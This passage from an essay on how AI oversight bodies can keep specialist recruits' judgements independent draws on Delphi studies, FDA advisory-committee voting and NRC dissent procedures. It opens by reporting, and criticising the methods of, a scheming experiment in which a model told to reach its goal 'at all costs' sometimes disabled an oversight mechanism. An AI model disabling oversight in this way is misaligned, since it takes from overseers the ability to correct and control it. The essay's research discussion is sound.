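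Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism, which the researchers counted as scheming. A psychologist would want to know how often the model disabled it without the forceful instruction.

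The researchers who wrote the paper wanted better methods because they thought the risk was serious. Their dissent shows that staff at an oversight body can publicly challenge the AI safety community, at least when a senior colleague leads them and a dozen people sign. A lone recruit on a short contract would find it much harder. It is unclear whether the paper changed the institute's own tests. When Anthropic later investigated its models' intrusions into real systems, it ran controlled comparisons of the kind the paper recommends, but it may have had other reasons for doing so.

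The best-known recent dissent at the laboratories came from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports Robinson's view that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

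Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). This work put him close to the centre of the company's safety efforts, so whatever his original training, his resignation is evidence about safety staff in general rather than about outside recruits. He may well have raised the same concerns internally, but readers of the 12 reports could not have known whether he thought the company was being careful enough.

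Some people responded to his essay by demanding that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. The same information would be useful about the people who sign the safety reports, because staff who stay may also own shares that a successful launch would make more valuable.

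## How can an oversight body keep recruits' judgements independent, and check that they are?

Readers of a joint safety report cannot tell whether a toxicologist on the panel agreed with it, deferred to colleagues or never formed a view. The body that published the report may not know either, unless it records each reviewer's opinion before colleagues can influence it. A separate unit, like those some American agencies created for economists, gives specialists some protection from managers in other offices. But the specialists still have to meet with people who know more about the AI models, so several organisations have changed how those meetings work.

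### Writing judgements down first

The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces a meeting with a series of questionnaires. Experts answer alone and give their reasons. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and arguments without names, and the experts can revise their answers. After several rounds, the coordinator usually takes the median answer.

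Dalkey and Helmer described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five questionnaires the range was far narrower. Nobody could check whether the final answers were closer to the truth. Experts may converge because they have learned something or only because they have deferred to the group's median.

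Later researchers used questions with known answers. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of separate individuals in 12 studies and less accurate in two. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. Many of the experiments had students answer general knowledge questions.

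Anonymity is hard to keep on a panel with one virologist, because everyone will recognise her arguments. An AI oversight body could still have every reviewer send a private estimate, with reasons, to someone outside the panel before the meeting. The reviewers would need to see the test data without the engineers' verdict on it, or that verdict would influence their estimates.

### Facts that only one member knows

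A recruit is most useful for knowledge that nobody else on the panel has, but groups tend to neglect it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus gave each member only some of the candidate's good points, though the members had all the information between them. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose the best candidate.

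Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact only one of them knows will come up 30 per cent.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that discussed more of the unshared information made better decisions.

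Two findings suggest remedies. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum reported in 1995 that groups discussed more unshared information when everyone knew each member's area of expertise. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups were better at finding the right answer when their members started with different preferences, even if no member had favoured that answer at first. A recruit who disagrees with the insiders can therefore help a panel even when the recruit is wrong.

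Most of these experiments brought strangers together briefly and gave them invented facts. The problem may be milder on an expert panel, where a virologist knows she is the only virologist present. But she may not know which of her facts the engineers lack, so the chair could ask her directly what the test report leaves out.

### How the FDA changed its votes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs and medical devices. The committees include doctors, statisticians, and patient and consumer representatives. Until the end of July 2007, members voted aloud in turn and gave their reasons, so the last to vote had heard everyone else. At a 1999 meeting on Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew five years later because of heart risks, the member who had to vote first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this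 difficult question."

Since August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later mostly with electronic buttons. They announce and explain their votes only afterwards. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2015) examines this procedure as a case study. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) rejects fully secret ballots because the public should be able to see which expert holds which opinion. It also tells chairs to ask for every member's views before the vote.

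Unanimous votes fell from about 45 per cent of questions to 26 per cent. This matters because the FDA follows unanimous advice 97 per cent of the time and majority advice 82 per cent of the time. Two research teams have studied the change and explain it differently.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, attribute it to *herding*, or following earlier votes against one's own assessment. They fitted a model of voting to more than 10,000 votes from before and after the change. About half the members were willing to follow earlier votes, but only 9 per cent of votes cast in turn changed as a result. Even that small share had a large effect on unanimity. In simulations where the evidence favoured neither answer, committees were unanimous 25 per cent of the time when members voted in turn, compared with 9 per cent when they voted at the same time.

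Newham and Midjord estimate that 55 per cent of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38 per cent of regular members, whose own information was also more accurate. This is discouraging for an AI institute that brings in specialists for a single review. Patient representatives were the least likely to consider earlier votes, at 32 per cent, though that estimate is very uncertain. Their own information was less accurate, so their independence did not make their judgements especially reliable.

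Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, give more weight to the discussion before the vote. Members who must vote without hearing other people's votes have a reason to ask questions first, since they can't wait to see what others decide. They analysed the transcripts of 563 meetings and measured the breadth of each discussion by how widely its words varied in meaning. After 2007, discussions covered more ground, quieter members spoke more, and the share of questions that members put to one another rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent. The broader discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity, after allowing for other differences between meetings.

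Breadth increased by only about 3 per cent on each dimension of their measure. Splitting an effect this way is never very exact, and herding and lazier discussion could easily both have contributed. The remedy is the same either way, and Chan and Markou summarise it as "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments".

They also found that discussions ranged more widely when a committee had members from more professions, and when its members had served together more often. These results support recruiting from several fields and keeping recruits for more than one review. The FDA may soon provide more evidence, since it began a nationwide search in September for new experts and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026).

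The evidence that simultaneous voting improved the committees' decisions is weaker. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, the share later withdrawn for safety or efficacy reasons fell from 8.6 per cent (6 of 70) to 3.4 per cent (5 of 145). In *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* (Goizueta Business School, Emory University), Chan calls decisions made by simultaneous voting "more than twice as effective". Eleven withdrawals are too few to support that claim. Drugs approved later have also had less time for problems to emerge, and the difference was not statistically significant once Chan and Markou allowed for this.

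The result for serious safety warnings is stronger. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most severe warning, the share that later received one fell from 32.6 to 8.8 per cent, and the difference remained after the same adjustment. But every committee changed how it voted at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years.

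Even when votes are hidden, members can influence one another in the discussion beforehand. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analysed an FDA heart-device panel's meetings from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. Perhaps the early speakers had already won over the undecided. An AI panel could draw the speaking order by lot or have the head of testing speak last.

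### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

Private votes help a recruit during a review, but some disagreements begin or continue after the panel has decided. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for these. Staff who work on a draft document can file a *non-concurrence*, in which they refuse to approve the document and give their reasons in writing. A *differing professional opinion* challenges a position the commission has already adopted. The NRC says this second procedure dates from about 1976 and is open to contractors as well as employees.

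A panel of three normally reviews a differing professional opinion and advises a senior manager, who decides. The objector can appeal to the commission's top staff official. Objectors can submit an opinion anonymously, but in an office with only one psychologist, colleagues would soon work out who wrote an opinion about, say, crew fatigue.

Many people who used these procedures regretted it. Government Executive (2014) reported that 25 per cent of staff who had filed formal objections said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards. Only 32 per cent said the commission had fully considered their views before deciding. The inspector general's office confirmed several complaints that objectors had received poor performance reviews. Utility Dive describes a later internal study that included a 2016 survey of people who had used the procedures. Every respondent felt excluded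 from work and passed over for promotion, but Utility Dive does not say how many responded.

People who file objections have already lost an argument with their managers, so they would probably be less satisfied than other staff under any procedure. None of these surveys checked whether the objectors were right.

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) draws on more than 400 concerns about the two procedures, gathered by the commission's enforcement office. Staff who had objected mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who handled the objections mostly worried about the time they took. Harrison recommended an ombudsman to help settle disputes early, and quicker handling of repeated or minor objections, but did not want to restrict who could object. Time was still a concern in 2025, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC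 Organizational Culture* argued that the commission should hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them.

Written objections are useful even when managers reject them, because they leave a record that outsiders can ask to see. In September 2026 the commission was rewriting much of its rulebook under an executive order. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for every formal objection staff had made to the changes, with management's replies.

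An AI oversight body that must respond to a new model within weeks could not run a three-person inquiry into every disagreement. It could instead let any reviewer attach a page of dissent to the report and require the decision-maker to answer it in writing. Counting the dissents would not show whether this worked because, as Harrison points out, the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A year without objections could mean that reviewers agreed or that they were afraid to object.

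### Slower decisions, friction and being ignored

A full Delphi exercise may take several weeks, and FDA committees usually spend a whole day on one product. Private estimates are much quicker, since a reviewer who has read the evidence can write down ten probabilities in a few minutes.

Recruits who keep their own views may also form a rival camp. Thatcher and Patel combined 39 studies in *Demographic Faultlines* (2011) and found that teams that divide clearly into subgroups have more conflict and tend to perform worse. Differences in sex and race divided teams more strongly than differences in professional background, so a mixed panel of engineers and biologists may get on better than these findings suggest. Members of the FDA's committees used more positive language after the 2007 change, which is some evidence that independent voting doesn't have to make people hostile.

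The most serious risk is that the body may pay for independent advice and then disregard it. In 2020 an FDA committee voted heavily against accepting the main evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA approved it the next year, and three of the advisers resigned. By early 2024 the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug. The committee's independence did not help patients in the meantime, although its public vote let everyone see that the FDA had overruled its experts.

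### A test that an AI oversight body could run

An AI oversight body could adopt all these procedures and still not know whether its recruits think independently. To find out, it would need to compare their judgements with what later happened.

Before a review meeting, each reviewer would privately estimate the probability of several events whose outcomes will soon be known. One might be that an outside evaluator gets the model past a particular safeguard within 20 hours of trying. After the meeting, the reviewers would privately estimate each probability again. Someone outside the panel would keep both sets of estimates until the evaluator had finished.

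The outcome is 1 if the evaluator finds the failure and 0 otherwise. A reviewer's error is their probability minus the outcome. The score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better.

In this invented example, three recruits start with the same estimates but respond differently to the discussion. The percentages are estimates of the chance that the evaluator will find a failure.

| Question | Failure found? | Insiders' average, before | All three recruits, before | Independent recruit, after | Learning recruit, after | Deferring recruit, after |
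|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | No | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | Yes | 80% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | No | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The body can measure how far a recruit moved towards the insiders by dividing the change in the recruit's estimate by the original gap between them. On question 1, the insiders were at 20 per cent and the deferring recruit moved from 60 to 40, which is half the gap. The next table gives the results.

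| Measure | Independent | Learning | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit's average squared error, before | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Recruit's average squared error, after | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Movement where the insiders were closer to the truth | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Movement where the recruit was closer to the truth | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Squared error of a panel that gives the recruit half the weight | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
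| Correlation of the recruit's errors with the insiders', after | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The learning recruit and the deferring recruit both moved halfway on average, so the amount of movement does not distinguish them. The learning recruit moved only on questions 2 and 3, where the insiders were closer to the truth, presumably because their reasons were better there. The deferring recruit moved just as far when the insiders were wrong.

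Deference left that recruit's own score unchanged but raised the panel's error from 0.26 to 0.29. A body that checked only for a drop in each person's accuracy would have missed this. Deference can even improve a recruit's own score, as it did in the earlier panel example, so the two rows on movement matter more than the change in accuracy.

The correlations in the last row are highest for the learning recruit, who helped the panel most, because two people who have both found the right answer also share whatever error remains. A high correlation after discussion can therefore result from either learning or deference, so the body should measure independence using the estimates from before the meeting.

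Even those correlations look alarmingly high. Before the discussion, the recruits and the insiders disagreed about every question, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.74. This happens because each outcome is either yes or no. When a failure that few people expected occurs, everyone's estimate is too low, however independently they reached it. The body should therefore compare correlations instead of judging each one by its size alone. If two insiders' errors correlate at 0.85 on average, and an insider's and a recruit's at 0.70 on the same questions, the recruits are adding some independence. If both figures are 0.85, the recruits are probably no more independent than another insider would be.

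Questions with a numerical answer reduce this problem. Reviewers could estimate how many of 200 attempts will get past a safeguard, because that number depends much less on luck than the result of a single attempt does.

The body could also run a small experiment in which reviewers discuss the evidence but keep their estimates private on a random half of the questions. If recruits moved towards the insiders' estimates only when they heard them, they were probably influenced by the numbers rather than the evidence. The body could use the same records to check whether insiders ever moved towards recruits.

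### How many questions would it take?

Four questions can illustrate the method but are far too few to judge anyone. Standard formulas suggest a body would need about 70 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.2. Telling 0.6 from 0.5 would take about 760. These figures are rough because the formulas assume that errors follow a bell curve and that the two correlations come from separate sets of questions.

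A body that reviewed six models a year and asked 12 questions about each would have 72 questions. But questions about the same model tend to go the same way, since a model with one weak safeguard often has others. If the errors on them correlate at 0.3, the formula for the effective number of judges applies to questions too:

6 × 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 16.7

So a year's work would count as about 17 independent questions, and it would take roughly four years to reach 70. Many recruits on 24-month contracts would have left by then. Several oversight bodies could reach 70 sooner by asking the same questions and pooling the answers. They could also use old test results that the reviewers have not seen.

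Few of the most important judgements in AI oversight will ever have a clear outcome. If a body persuades a developer to hold a model back, nobody learns what the model would have done. Chan and Markou had the same problem with drugs that the FDA rejected, so they could count only one of the two kinds of mistake. A developer may also fix a fault after the review, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. If a later test finds nothing, the model may be safe or the test may have been too weak.

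The people who run the deciding test are often also insiders. They could share the blind spot the body is trying to detect, and would then mark a recruit wrong for correctly expecting a failure. An evaluator from outside the body should settle the questions without first seeing the estimates, using a procedure fixed in advance.

That leaves mostly short-term, technical questions, and independence on those may not carry over to larger ones. In the 2022 forecasting tournament on extinction, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to people's views of long-run risk. A recruit could accurately predict whether a safeguard will fail next month but still repeat the insiders' opinion on whether humans could lose control of AI. On questions like that, the body can record how much people change their views, but it can't check whether the changes were justified.

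Using the scores to decide promotions would be a mistake, because rewarding individual accuracy encourages deference, and rewarding independence could lead recruits to exaggerate their disagreements. The scores are safer as a check on how the panel works.

### Does technical training make recruits less independent?

Training in machine learning would make recruits less dependent on insiders, but it could also make their errors more like the insiders' errors.

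The earlier example of five insiders and five recruits gives a sense of how much this could matter. Recruits whose errors had twice the insiders' variance gave the panel a variance of 0.57 at the best weights. Suppose training makes them as accurate as the insiders but raises the correlation between the two groups' errors from 0.2 to 0.4. The variance becomes

(0.68 + 0.68 + 2 × 0.4)/4 = 0.54

so the training was worth having. If it raised the correlation above about 0.47, the panel would have done better to leave the recruits untrained and give them less weight. Few bodies could set those weights well, and with equal weights the untrained recruits gave a variance of 0.65. Training would then pay even if the recruits' errors became as correlated with the insiders' as the insiders' are with one another.

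This calculation leaves out shared bias, which is the stronger reason for caution. If a course wrongly teaches that a standard method reveals everything a model can do, everyone who takes the course will underestimate the danger in the same way.

The evidence on the FDA's regular committee members is mildly encouraging, since they had better information than temporary members and followed others less. But their advantage may have come from confidence in the committee room, and they had not been taught by the people they were supposed to check.

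The course's content probably matters a good deal. Biologists who learn to run a test and read its raw records can check the engineers' claims, but they may just repeat those claims more fluently if they learn mainly which results the engineers find reassuring. Some recruits could instead have an engineer working for them who runs the tests they request, though that takes up scarce technical staff.

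A body that already collects private estimates could measure the effect of training. It could train half its recruits first and compare the two halves' estimates on the same questions. With only a few people in each group, the comparison would miss small changes. It might still reveal a large one, such as trained recruits' private estimates matching the insiders' almost exactly without becoming more accurate.
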